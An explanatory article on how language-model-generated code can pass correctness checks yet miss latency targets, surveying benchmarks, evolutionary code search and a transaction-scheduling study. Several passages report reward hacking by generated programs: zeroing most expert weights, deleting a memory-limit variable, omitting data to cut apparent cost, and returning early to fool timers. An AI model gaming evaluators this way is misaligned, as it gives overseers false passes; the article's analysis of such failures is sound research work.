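# Violations of latency targets and other performance constraints in automatically generated code

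## What a latency target is and how code is generated against one

A latency target is a limit on how long a program may take to answer a request under stated conditions, such as the number of requests that arrive each second. Code from a language model can return the right result and still exceed this limit. The usual checks on generated code compare its outputs with the expected ones, so a slow program passes if its outputs are correct.

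Software engineers distinguish functional requirements, which state what code must compute or do, from non-functional requirements, which limit how it does so, for instance in time, memory, energy or money. The international quality standard ISO/IEC 25010 classifies time under "performance efficiency". Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, also distinguishes the two kinds of requirement and notes that functional measures alone cannot show that code meets its non-functional requirements. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of their code, starts from the premise that correct code may still use too many resources to run repeatedly.

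### Latency, load and percentiles

Latency is the time from a request to its answer, including any time the request waits to be processed. Throughput is the number of requests a system answers per second. Improving one can worsen the other: a server that collects fifty requests and processes them together may answer more requests per second, but the first request in each batch must wait for the other forty-nine to arrive.

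The two also depend on each other through load. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, states that a higher request rate often brings larger latencies, and that many services have a "performance cliff" beyond some load. A latency figure therefore means little without a request rate. An average rate can also be misleading. In one of the chapter's examples, a system receives 200 requests in every even-numbered second and none in the others, so its average load is 100 requests a second, but half the time it has to handle twice that.

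An average latency can also hide slow requests. Google describes a service where a typical request takes about 50 ms and 5% of requests take 20 times as long. If the remaining 95% took exactly 50 ms, the average would be 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 97.5 ms. The service would meet a target of "under 100 ms on average" even though one request in twenty took a second. Engineers therefore prefer percentiles. The p99 latency is the time within which 99% of requests finish, which is one second for this service.

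Operators call a latency target for a running service a service-level objective, or SLO. Google recommends that an SLO specify how to measure it and when it applies. It also matters where latency is measured, because a server can respond quickly while slow code in the browser keeps the user waiting.

A target of this kind is soft. A p99 limit already lets one request in a hundred run late, and Google advises operators to add an error budget, a rate at which the service may miss its SLO. A deadline is a time by which one particular job must finish, and it is hard if a single miss counts as failure. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models write policies for running cloud jobs on spot instances, which are typically 60% to 90% cheaper than ordinary rented machines but which the provider can take back at any moment. A policy was valid only if every job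 met its deadline, however much money it saved.

The saving in that experiment is the objective, the quantity a search tries to improve. The deadlines are constraints, limits that a solution must meet however much it improves the objective. A version of the code that meets every constraint is a feasible candidate.

### A correct function that misses its target

Suppose a web shop needs a function that ranks products and removes repeated listings. Each request contains a list of products and some facts about the customer, and the function returns the ranked list. The shop wants to answer 99% of requests within 100 ms at 200 requests a second. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

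A language model writes a version that scores the products, sorts them and finds repeats by comparing every product with every other. It ranks the products correctly and passes all the shop's unit tests, which run the function on fixed lists of up to 50 products and check the outputs. But a list of n products needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so a list ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. If one comparison takes 20 nanoseconds and the rest of the function takes almost no time, the running times are as follows.

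| Input | Products | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unit test | 50 | 1,225 | 0.02 ms |
| Ordinary request | 500 | 124,750 | 2.5 ms |
| Rare request (1 in 200) | 5,000 | 12,497,500 | 250 ms |

Even this looks harmless if someone times the requests one by one. The average is 3.7 ms, and the p99 is 2.5 ms because 99.5% of requests finish in that time.

Now suppose 200 requests arrive each second, evenly spaced, at a single worker process that handles them in order. Once a second, a long list occupies the worker for 250 ms. The ordinary requests arriving behind it add half a second of work every second (200 × 2.5 ms), so the backlog shrinks at only half the normal speed and takes about 300 ms to fall from 250 ms to 100 ms. About 60 ordinary requests arrive during that time, and all of them are answered too late. Roughly 30% of all requests miss the limit, although only 0.5%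 were slow on their own, and the p99 latency is close to 250 ms.

With four workers the same code would probably meet the target, because a worker would nearly always be free for an ordinary request and only the long lists would be late. The target therefore has to include the hardware among its conditions. A lookup table of products already seen would also be an easy fix in the code, since it finds the same repeats in one pass. The rankings come out identical, so comparing outputs could not have distinguished the two versions.

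### Three ways of generating the code

In the simplest method, someone describes the ranking function in a prompt and the model writes the code once. Researchers usually score this with Pass@1, the fraction of benchmark tasks that a model solves correctly on its first attempt. The model gets no measurement of how long its code takes, and the latency target can enter only as words in the prompt. Pereira tested such wording on 164 small programming tasks, with requirements that ranged from a single line to a detailed paragraph.

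A coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor uses tools to edit files and run tests, then reads the errors and tries again. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system in which the agent also writes its own tools and runs experiments before it submits a candidate. Such an agent could build a load test for the ranking function and discover the 250 ms requests by itself. But if the shop supplies only its unit tests, the version that compares every pair passes them all, and the agent may well stop there.

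The remaining way is evolutionary search, a loop that changes earlier candidates, scores the results and builds on the better ones. Google DeepMind (2025) drew wide attention to the method with AlphaEvolve, which pairs its Gemini language models with automated evaluators. The company has used AlphaEvolve on its data centres, chip design and AI training. When Google Cloud opened the system to customers in a private preview, it named lower latency in a data centre as one possible use. An earlier system, FunSearch, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and optimised one metric. AlphaEvolve handles files of up to hundreds of lines and can optimise several metrics at once, according to a comparison reproduced in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025).

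These methods overlap. Cheng and colleagues regard coding assistants as an interactive form of the same loop, and some search programs now use an agent where earlier ones used a single model call.

### Once round the search loop

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into five components: one builds the prompt, one generates the code, one evaluates it, one stores the results, and one selects what goes into the next prompt.

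The process starts with a prompt, which usually contains a task description, one or more earlier programs, their scores, and rules for writing the edit (*ThetaEvolve*, 2025). Here the earlier program is the version that compares every pair.

The model returns a change to that program, often as a block that lists the lines to find and their replacements. For example, the change might replace the comparisons with a lookup table. The search program applies the edit to produce a new candidate.

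Next the evaluator runs the candidate on a prepared set of inputs, checks it and scores it. The user normally writes the evaluator, and every later step depends on the score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used AlphaEvolve, states that the system "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", where the harness is the fixed code that runs and scores each candidate. If the shop's evaluator scores only the quality of the rankings, the lookup table does not raise the score, and the search is as likely to build on the slow version as on the fast one.

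A time limit inside the evaluator does not ensure that generated code meets a latency target. Georgiev and colleagues give each program a fixed budget, for example 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. This limit keeps the search's compute use manageable, but a ranking function that takes 250 ms would fall well within it even if its latency target were shorter.

The candidate then goes into a database with its score and any feedback. Some systems check the candidate before storing it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents a system in which a second agent reviews the candidates and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function.

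Last, the search selects programs for the next prompt. It favours high scores but keeps some variety, because a search that follows only its current best can get stuck early. Cheng and colleagues report that ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, builds only on correct programs, while OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, does not have this restriction. Most of their tasks ran for 100 rounds, which took about one to eight hours and cost at most $30. People also spent a few hours to a few days on each task, partly on the evaluator.

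### Four cases that are easy to confuse

A complaint that a generated function is slow can point to quite different faults, or to no fault at all.

The code may ignore the constraint, as the version that compares every pair does. A version that holds requests back for 150 ms to rank them in bulk would also ignore it. Cheng and colleagues classify such failures as "misaligned objectives" and give the example of a throughput gain that breaks a latency SLO. The code does the task without deception, and anyone who measures latency at the target load will see the violation.

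Code can also fit its test data too closely. If the evaluator replays the same 1,000 recorded requests every time, a candidate could store the finished rankings for all of them. It would really be fast on those requests, but the measurement wouldn't show how fast it would be on new ones. Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in cloud scheduling, where some policies performed very poorly on patterns of machine availability that were not in the evaluation.

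In reward hacking, code raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task. Cheng and colleagues found an example when they evolved programs to spread the parts of a large AI model, called "experts", evenly over several processors. One program achieved a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers prevented this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. A timing exploit is a form of reward hacking that makes code look faster than it is. For example, a function may return before its work is finished, so that the clock stops too soon.

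Code can be slow and still meet its latency target. A ranking function with a p99 latency of 90 ms meets the shop's target, even if another version takes 20 ms. Whether the faster version is worth having depends on whether speed is also an objective. Google recommends keeping some safety margin inside a target but warns against performing much better than the target requires, because users come to rely on the speed they get.

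Three measurements at 200 requests a second are usually enough to tell these cases apart. The table applies when the evaluator has a latency check and the outside checks cover both the rankings and the times.

| Case | Evaluator's own check | Same requests, checked from outside | New requests, checked from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the constraint | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fits its test data too closely | Passes | Passes | Fails |
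| Exploits the evaluator | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Slow but within its limit | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Both middle rows result in a false pass, which is a candidate that breaks the target but is recorded as meeting it. The two rows overlap somewhat. Cheng and colleagues count hard-coded behaviour as overfitting, but a program that stores the answers to its own test could also count as reward hacking. For repairing the evaluator, it is more useful to know whether the measurement was accurate. If it was, the evaluator needs different requests. If it was not, someone has to fix the measurement before more requests will help.

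## How often generated code is correct but too slow

Several groups timed correct code from language models in 2026. Some timed single functions and others whole applications, but nearly all compared the code with other code, such as another model's solution or a developer's fix. A study that reports only the ratio between two running times cannot show how often code misses a latency target, because that depends on the actual times. Suppose one version of the shop's ranking function takes 1.6 times as long as the best version available (the numbers are again illustrative). If the best version has a p99 latency of 20 ms, the slower one has about 32 ms and meets the 100 ms target, but if the best version has 70 ms, the slower one has 112 ms and misses it.

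Researchers had already found that correct generated code could be slow. NoFunEval, a benchmark from 2024, tested models on efficiency, security and maintainability, and models with strong functional results generally did worse on these. Also in 2024, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that GPT-4's solutions took 3.12 times as long as the reference solutions. Both studies tested models that have long been replaced.

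### Functions and small programs

*PerfArena*, the most current comparison, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same problems in seven programming languages, with one attempt at each problem in each language. The example prompt in the paper specifies the form of the solution but does not ask for fast code.

One set of problems has 99 LeetCode exercises, which usually need a single function. The other has ten longer programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a collection of heavy computations such as simulating the motion of planets. The researchers picked the 99 exercises from 1,973 by looking for those where users' slow submissions took many times longer than fast ones. This selection favours problems where the choice of algorithm matters, so the gaps between models would probably be smaller on an arbitrary set.

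*PerfArena* times only programs with correct outputs. For a LeetCode exercise, its harness calls the function repeatedly on the same input for about a second and divides the time by the number of calls. The paper calls the result latency, but it is the average time of one call on an otherwise idle machine and includes no time spent waiting behind other requests.

To rank the models, the researchers compare them in pairs. Whenever two models both solve a problem in the same language, the faster solution wins a "duel". Times that differ by less than the measurement noise (1.7% for the exercises, 3.7% for the longer programs) count as a tie. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then gives each language model *i* a strength *s*ᵢ such that

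P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A model with strength 3 would beat a model with strength 2 in 60% of duels. The published score is a model's average chance of beating another model on a problem that both solve, so an average model scores 50%.

Duels avoid the distortion that comes from averaging over only the problems a model solves. GPT-5.4 mini fails 27% of the hard exercises but only 1% of the easy ones, so its average would leave out many of the hardest. On LeetCode, it would rank second if the researchers simply averaged how far each model's code was from the best, but it ranks ninth in duels.

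The table gives the results for six of the 13 models. Costs are in US cents per correct solution.

| Model | Exercises: solved | Exercises: duels won | Exercises: cost | Longer programs: solved | Longer programs: duels won | Longer programs: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 62% | 1.1 | 100% | 72% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 58% | 1.5 | 97.1% | 63% | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | 53% | 2.9 | 97.1% | 65% | 20.0 |
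| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | 1.6 | 90.0% | 45% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1% | 46% | 0.1 | 74.3% | 25% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 47% | 0.1 | 34.3% | 31% | 0.5 |

GPT-6 Astra is the only model that no other model beats significantly on time, energy or memory in either the exercises or the longer programs. When Astra and another model both solve a problem, the other model's code takes on average 1.14 to 1.61 times as long to run for the exercises and 1.2 to 3.61 times as long for the longer programs. The gap between correct solutions to a single problem is often larger. For the typical problem and language, the slowest correct solution takes 2.1 times as long as the fastest among the exercises and 4.3 times as long among the longer programs. Noise does not explain these gaps, because repeated runs of one solution differ by only 1% to 3%.

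Correctness is a weak guide to speed. Of the 13 models, Grok 4.6 writes the slowest code, although it solves 98.4% of the exercises. Models that solve more exercises tend to write faster code (a correlation of 0.59), but the correlation was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for running multiple statistical tests. The models' ranking also changes with the language. GPT-5.4 mini ranks fourth in C++ and twelfth in PHP.

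Energy use closely follows running time, because a program that runs longer draws power for longer. Peak memory hardly differs between models on the exercises, possibly because the language runtime uses most of it.

More expensive models write faster code only up to a point. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini cost one-eighth to one-twelfth as much as Astra per correct solution. Their code takes 1.23 times as long as Astra's on the exercises, but 2.76 and 3.61 times as long on the longer programs. Among the more expensive models, the link between cost and speed mostly disappears. Claude Fable 5.1 costs 2.6 times as much as Astra per correct exercise and about five times as much per correct longer program, but its code isn't faster. For the longer programs, the correlation between cost and speed is 0.81 across all models. It falls to 0.53 without the four cheapest, which is not significant with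 only nine models left.

These results compare the speed of each model's code with that of other models' code and include no human-written solutions, so even the fastest solution could be slow by a specialist's standards. The problems and many fast solutions to them are also public, and the models may have memorised some of these solutions. If so, their code for new problems could be slower than these results suggest.

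### Whole applications

*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAL-Bench, a benchmark that asks a model to write an entire application in one pass. Each of its 38 tasks is based on a real Python project on GitHub. The model receives a short description of what the application should do and a list of the modules it should contain. The benchmark then runs tests on the result, using only tests that the original project passes.

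The 11 standard models passed 33.98% of the functional tests on average. Five "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, averaged 30.23%, and no model got above 45%. Non-functional scores were higher, at 52.25% for standard models and 49.57% for thinking models. Pan and colleagues conclude that functional correctness is the main bottleneck, and that better non-functional scores do not make up for poor correctness.

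However, the two percentages are on different scales. The functional score is the share of tests passed, while the non-functional score is a weighted average of five qualities, most of them measured relative to the original project. Maintainability counts for 36% of that average, security for 24% and robustness for 16%. Efficiency counts for 12%, and the use of memory and processor time for another 12%.

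The efficiency score is

*E* = min(1, *T*ref / *T*gen),

where *T*ref is the time the original project needs for the efficiency tests and *T*gen is the time the generated one needs. An application that takes twice as long as the original scores 0.5, and a faster one still scores only 1. Maintainability works differently: its formula gives 0.5 to code that is exactly as maintainable as the original. A perfect copy of the original project would therefore have a non-functional score of 82%, not 100%.

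Speed also has little influence on the total. The standard models average 34.47% on efficiency, which contributes about 4 of the 52 points, while security contributes 21. The total of 52.25% is therefore not evidence that half of the applications are fast enough.

Even the efficiency score on its own is hard to interpret, because *E* is zero if the efficiency tests fail. An average of 34% could mean that every application works but takes about three times as long as the original, or that about a third match the original's speed and the rest are broken. The average functional score is almost the same, so broken code probably accounts for much of the result, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

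The same problem affects an experiment with GPT-5.2 by Pan and colleagues, who tried three common ways of improving generated code: one round of self-repair using generated tests, automatic repair of missing dependencies, and writing a plan first. Functional scores stayed between 37.7% and 41.2%, against 41.8% without any of these steps, but efficiency scores fell from 42.8% to between 14.4% and 21%. With planning, functional correctness hardly changed while efficiency dropped by two thirds. Either the code became slower or more of it failed on the efficiency tests in particular, and a team that ran only the functional tests would have missed either change.

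RAL-Bench thus measures whether generated code is slower than the original project, but its results mix slow code with code that does not work. The newest models it tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are several releases behind those in *PerfArena*, so its functional scores are probably too low for current models.

### Changes to existing repositories

Coding agents often change existing programs. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, studied whether some bug fixes that pass all their tests run slower than others. They used SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live, two collections of real bug reports from Python projects. Each report comes with tests that fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each tried to fix the bugs, using the same simple agent. For 262 bugs, there were at least two different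 correct fixes, including the original developer's. The researchers ran the relevant test thousands of times with each fix and compared the times.

In 34.73% of these cases the running times differed significantly, but most of the differences were tiny. The standard deviation of the fixes' running times, divided by their average, had a median of 0.59% and a maximum of 132%. On average, each model's fixes ran within about 1% of the speed of the developers' fixes, and three of the four models' fixes were slightly faster. This is partly because many fixes were the same. About a third of Claude's were identical to the developer's apart from comments and formatting.

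One of the larger differences comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Its developers had replaced a heavy component for comparing version numbers with a lighter one, which cut the package's load time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds but introduced a bug. DeepSeek fixed the bug the way the developers did, and the repeated test took 3.97 seconds. GPT and Qwen brought back the heavy component, and the test took 9.15 seconds. Claude used the heavy component only when the lighter one failed, and the test took 5.49 seconds. These times cover a very large number of calls, so few users would notice the difference in a single call. But GPT and Qwen undid the earlier performance improvement and Claude partly undid it, and all four fixes still passed the test.

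The small typical difference may not hold for code that does a lot of input and output or handles large inputs. Peng and colleagues started with 1,000 bug reports and kept 339 whose tests they could time reliably. They removed 206 because the tests read files, used the network or did other input and output, which is where many web services spend their time. The remaining tests, like the shop's unit tests, were written to check outputs, so they may use inputs too small to reveal a slow algorithm.

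Peng and colleagues also report that the models that fixed the most bugs tended to write the slowest fixes, with the two rankings nearly reversed. This is weak evidence for a reversal, because the comparison covers only four models and the speed differences are about 2%. The result is consistent with *PerfArena*'s finding that success on functional tests does not predict speed well.

In other benchmarks, an agent has to make a repository faster. The best known are SWE-Perf, GSO and SWE-fficiency, which compare the agent's speed-up with an expert's. According to Qi and colleagues' summary of the first results, from 2025, agents solved under 5% of the 102 tasks in GSO and reached less than 0.23 times the expert's speed-up across the 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency. These scores are older than the models in *PerfArena* and may not reflect current performance. In another experiment from 2025, Garg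 and colleagues let an agent benchmark its own fixes for 81 performance bugs in .NET software, and its success rate rose from 3% to 20%. This suggests that some of the early failures came from a lack of measurements.

These benchmarks compare an agent's speed-up with an expert's. This is an even less direct test of whether code misses a latency target than a comparison of running times, because an agent can achieve only a tenth of the expert's speed-up on a program that was already fast enough.

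### Performance fixes in real projects

Researchers time the generated code in benchmarks, but in open-source projects someone has to decide to time it. Developers propose changes to these projects through pull requests, which a maintainer either merges or rejects. Qi and colleagues searched 71,677 pull requests that coding agents had opened by October 2025 and found 1,262 that fix a performance problem. The agents included GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code.

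Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes they had reached a decision on. Only 11% of the fixes contained a performance test or benchmark, and those that did were no more likely to be merged. The agent's previous record in the project and the share of other agent pull requests that the project had accepted were better predictors of whether a fix was merged.

To see whether merged fixes worked, the researchers reran the code before and after 30 of them, using three sizes of input. Eighteen fixes delivered the claimed improvement, 3 made the code faster but by less than claimed, and 9 made no significant difference or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the code does on inputs that the project's tests did not cover, so some of the changed code may no longer be correct.

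The success rate of 18 in 30 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 75%. The 30 fixes may also be atypical, because all of them came with a change to the tests, while only 37% of the agents' performance fixes did. The evidence on rejected fixes is even weaker. The researchers could run 23 of them and confirmed the claimed improvement in 6, but they ran each version only three times and, for most fixes, used a workload that another AI agent had constructed.

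One merged fix closely resembles the shop's problem. A function in the scheduling software Cal.com took about 6 seconds to process hundreds of date ranges because it used nested loops. The coding agent Devin replaced the inner loop with a faster lookup and reported that the function then took about 70 ms. It also added a performance test with a limit of 2 seconds, which a maintainer suggested lowering to 1 second. The maintainers merged the change after 1.1 hours, and nobody reported measuring the improvement again. The test is unusual in this literature because it sets an absolute limit. A run of 900 ms would pass even the 1-second limit, although it would take almost 13 times as long as Devin reported.

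Some maintainers may have good reason to be cautious about agents' performance-related pull requests. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) sorted these requests into 52 topics and reports that projects reject them more often than agents' other pull requests. Changes to user interfaces had the highest rejection rate, while projects accepted low-level optimisations more often and more quickly.

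Human developers also write slow code. Chen and Shang found in 2017 that 19.6% of the changes to Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, and 67.4% of the changes to the Java library RxJava caused at least one significant slowdown, as Qi and colleagues note. To compare people and agents fairly, researchers would need to have both make the same changes to the same projects, then time the resulting code.

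### Why there is no rate for missed targets

*PerfArena*, RAL-Bench and Peng and colleagues measure running time relative to other code, and Qi and colleagues check whether a fix delivers a claimed improvement. None of these studies requires code to meet a request rate or p99 limit, so they don't show what percentage of correct generated code misses its latency target.

*PerfArena* comes closest to measuring how often correct code is too slow, because LeetCode rejects programs that exceed its time limit. These programs count as incorrect, along with programs that give wrong answers, crash or do not compile. Across all 13 models, 96.8% of the solutions to the exercises passed, so at most 3.2% can have exceeded the time limit. The true figure may be much lower, because rejections were most common in C++ (4.2%), the fastest of the seven languages, which suggests that most rejected programs had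 other faults. The limit also applies to one program running by itself on a fixed set of tests, so the shop's slow ranking function might well pass and still answer 30% of its requests late.

Counting time-limit failures as incorrect also removes the slowest programs from the speed comparison. A benchmark can then report that nearly all code is correct and that the correct code is reasonably fast, while the worst violations are counted as functional failures. Pan and colleagues similarly group timeouts with crashes and hangs in their analysis of failed applications. To measure how often code is too slow, evaluators should record timeouts as a separate result and, if possible, let the program finish to see whether its output is right.

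User reports do not provide a rate either. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 failures of coding agents among 16,586 GitHub issues, including cases where an agent's work exhausted memory or ran in an endless loop. Nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble, so these reports cannot show how often failures occur.

To measure how often correct programs are too slow, researchers could set a latency target for a stated request rate and hardware, generate many programs for the same task, and discard those with wrong outputs. They would then run the rest under load and calculate the share that miss the target. *PerfArena*'s solutions and measurements are public, so researchers could get a first approximation with little work by choosing a time limit for each problem and counting the correct solutions that exceed it. This approximation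 would still leave out waiting time.

How often correct code is too slow would depend heavily on the target and the hardware. If the shop's limit were 300 ms, for instance, the version that compares every pair would meet it even with one worker. The shop would therefore learn very little from a rate measured on another company's service. It would learn more by generating a few dozen ranking functions and testing the correct ones at 200 requests a second on its own machines.

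## How search programs and language models come to break a constraint

A search program builds on the candidates with the highest scores. It respects a latency limit only if breaking the limit lowers a candidate's score or rules the candidate out. The web shop's full problem is

maximise *Q*(*c*) subject to *L*(*c*) ≤ 100 ms,

where *Q*(*c*) is the quality of the rankings from candidate *c* and *L*(*c*) is its p99 latency at 200 requests a second. If the evaluator returns only *Q*(*c*), the search solves the problem without the limit.

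How much this matters depends on whether better rankings take longer to compute. Comparing every pair of products does not improve the rankings, so that slow version does not score higher. But suppose a candidate adds a larger statistical model that improves the rankings by 1% and raises the p99 latency to 180 ms (again, illustrative numbers). That candidate outscores the faster version every time, and later candidates start from the slower code.

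### Limits missing from the score

Evolutionary search was producing programs that passed tests by violating requirements the tests left out long before language models wrote the candidates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes one case involving GenProg, which repairs bugs by evolutionary search. GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, but the tests checked only whether the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

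A missing latency limit has the same effect but is harder to notice, because a ranking that took 250 ms looks the same as one that took 5 ms, while an empty list is visibly wrong.

A limit written into the program can also fail if candidates can edit it. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve to place several language models on shared graphics processors with limited memory. When they let the search rewrite the whole file, one generated program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and continued without the limit. In a task about copying data between clouds, another whole-file rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. Neither case involves latency, but a candidate could also remove a time limit stored in its own file.

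### Stand-ins for the real cost

Measuring the actual performance of every candidate can be slow, so many evaluators use a substitute that is quicker to measure. Superoptimisers, which search for the best sequence of machine instructions for a small task, did this early on. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) looked for the shortest sequence that computes a given function. Short code is often fast, but one division can take longer than several additions and shifts, so the shortest sequence is not always the fastest.

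STOKE, the program described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013), used a closer stand-in for running time, the sum of each instruction's typical latency. This sum is inaccurate for some programs because a processor can execute several instructions at once and memory access times vary. STOKE therefore used it only to guide the search, then timed the best candidates on a real processor.

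Optimising a stand-in score can make a program worse at its actual task, as a recent example shows. One of the December tasks was to improve a team of language-model agents that write software together. An automatic annotator counted the team's failures, such as poor coordination or missing verification, and the score was 1/(1 + *F*), where *F* is the number of failures. Two searches raised the team's success rate at completing programs from 40% to 47% and 53%. A third search, which could also change which agents were in the team, removed the agent that verified the work, and the success rate fell to 30%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the score, which penalised verification failures and so favoured a team that did no verification.

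### Better results that take longer

Many programs get a better result by examining more options. Suppose a program picks the option with the lowest value from *k* options whose values are random numbers between 0 and 1. The lowest value is 1/(*k* + 1) on average, which is 0.167 for 5 options, 0.020 for 50 and 0.002 for 500. Going from 50 options to 500 takes ten times as long and lowers the average by less than 0.02. Someone waiting for the answer would probably stop at 50 or earlier, but an evaluator that scores only the value of the chosen option will still give 500 the best score.

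In the Berkeley experiments, some candidates saved money by taking longer. In the study of spot instances, some early candidates cut costs so aggressively that they missed their deadlines. In the task about copying data between clouds, ShinkaEvolve periodically used a language model to summarise what had worked so far. The summary recommended reusing the same network links to save money, but simultaneous transfers over one link slow each other down. These ideas failed or scored worse because the evaluator in both tasks took the delay into account, and without that check they would have looked like improvements.

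### The transaction-scheduling study

The Berkeley group's work on databases is a more detailed case, in which candidates broke an explicit limit on running time. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database must carry out as a unit. Two transactions conflict if they use the same item and at least one writes to it, and one may then have to wait for the other. The order of the transactions therefore affects the total time a batch takes, called the makespan.

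*Towards Optimal Transaction Scheduling* (Cheng, Kabcenell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four transactions. Two read item *x* and then write item *z*, and the other two read *z* and then write *x*. Each read or write takes one unit of time. If the database alternates between the two kinds, nothing can overlap and the batch takes eight units. If it runs both transactions of one kind first, their reads can happen at the same time and the batch takes six units.

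Finding the best order is impractical for large batches because the number of possible orders grows too quickly. Some methods from factory scheduling find very good orders but can take up to 30 minutes for 15 transactions. The 2024 paper instead proposed Shortest Makespan First (SMF). It starts with a random transaction, then repeatedly draws a small random sample of the remaining ones and appends whichever adds the least to the makespan. With *n* transactions and a sample of *k*, this takes about *n* × *k* cost estimates. Cheng and colleagues found that a sample of five was enough, and that SMF's schedules came within 10% of those from the best slow methods.

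In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for a better scheduler than SMF under realistic conditions. The scheduler could not change its order later and could predict only which heavily used items a transaction would touch. It also had to run in time proportional to *n*, or O(*n*). The search found nothing better. Starting from a random scheduler, it arrived at SMF itself, possibly because the 2024 paper was in the language models' training data.

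Along the way, some candidates broke the O(*n*) limit with what the researchers call full greedy selection, which compares all the remaining transactions at every step instead of a random sample. For the 500 transactions in each test, SMF needs about 2,500 cost estimates, while full greedy selection needs 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750.

The evaluator scored the schedules with a simulator from the 2024 study. The simulator assigns one unit of time to every read or write and calculates the makespan, which is how long a schedule would take to execute. The 2024 paper notes that the makespan leaves out system overheads. By this definition, it also leaves out the time the scheduler spends choosing the order, although the papers do not state this. Two schedulers that produce the same order therefore get the same makespan, even if one takes a millisecond to choose it and the other takes a minute.

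The next table uses illustrative times to show the effect this omission can have. In this example, each cost estimate takes 100 nanoseconds, SMF's schedule takes 50 ms to execute, and the full greedy search finds a schedule that is 10% shorter.

| Scheduler | Cost estimates | Choosing the order | Executing the batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMF, sample of five | 2,500 | 0.25 ms | 50 ms | 50.25 ms |
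| Full greedy search | 124,750 | 12.5 ms | 45 ms | 57.5 ms |

The simulator would rate the full greedy search as 10% better, but the batch would finish 14% later.

Leaving running time out of the score may have led to the violations, but this is only an inference. A full greedy search is a textbook method, so a language model might write one regardless of how candidates are scored. The researchers do not report whether these candidates scored well or whether the search built on them. They state the O(*n*) limit but describe no check that enforced it, so the evaluator may have rejected the slow candidates or the researchers may have spotted them while reading the code. Timing the candidates in these tests would not have shown whether they met the limit, because all five workloads had 500 transactions and a single size cannot show how running time grows with *n*.

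The 2024 study avoided the problem in its final tests by running SMF inside RocksDB, a storage engine, and measuring real throughput. This measurement includes the time that scheduling takes away from other work. On workloads with few conflicts, where scheduling helps little, SMF reduced throughput by less than 5%.

### The same method without the limit

Cheng and colleagues then removed the O(*n*) limit and ran the search again for offline scheduling, in which the database knows a whole batch of transactions in advance. This time the search produced a new algorithm whose schedules were 34% shorter than SMF's.

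The new algorithm sorts the transactions by their number of writes and their length. It then takes out each transaction in turn and tries it in every position, which is even slower than the full greedy search that had broken the limit. Finally, it swaps random pairs and tries a few random orders. The paper gives the running time as O(*n*²), which matches the number of positions tried. However, the published code recalculates the length of the whole schedule for each position, so the work grows at least as fast as *n*³. For 500 transactions, one round calculates the lengths of 250,000 schedules of 500 transactions each. At the 100 nanoseconds per transaction assumed above, that takes 12.5 seconds, and the algorithm repeats the round until it finds no improvement.

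Whether this is a success depends on who has to wait. If the scheduler works while transactions are waiting, a slower one helps only if

extra time to choose the order < time saved in execution.

With the illustrative numbers above, a 34% shorter schedule saves 17 ms of execution but takes more than 12 seconds to plan. The shorter schedule is still a gain for a batch that the database prepares overnight, because nobody is waiting for the planning to finish.

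Offline scheduling can still have a time limit in practice. If new batches keep arriving, the database can plan the next one while it executes the current one, but a backlog builds up if planning takes longer than execution. The experiment set no such limit. It showed that a search can find better schedules, but a database that handles a steady stream of batches might not be able to use the algorithm.

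It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the extra running time, because the experiment did not separate its effect from that of more freedom to reorder transactions. The ADRS Team's *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, the researchers' blog post about the study, explains that they relaxed both the limit on running time and the rule against reordering. The offline scheduler was also given every read and write in advance, but that information alone probably explains little of the gain. In the 2024 study, SMF's makespan on one standard benchmark changed by less than 6% when it had information about only the most heavily used items.

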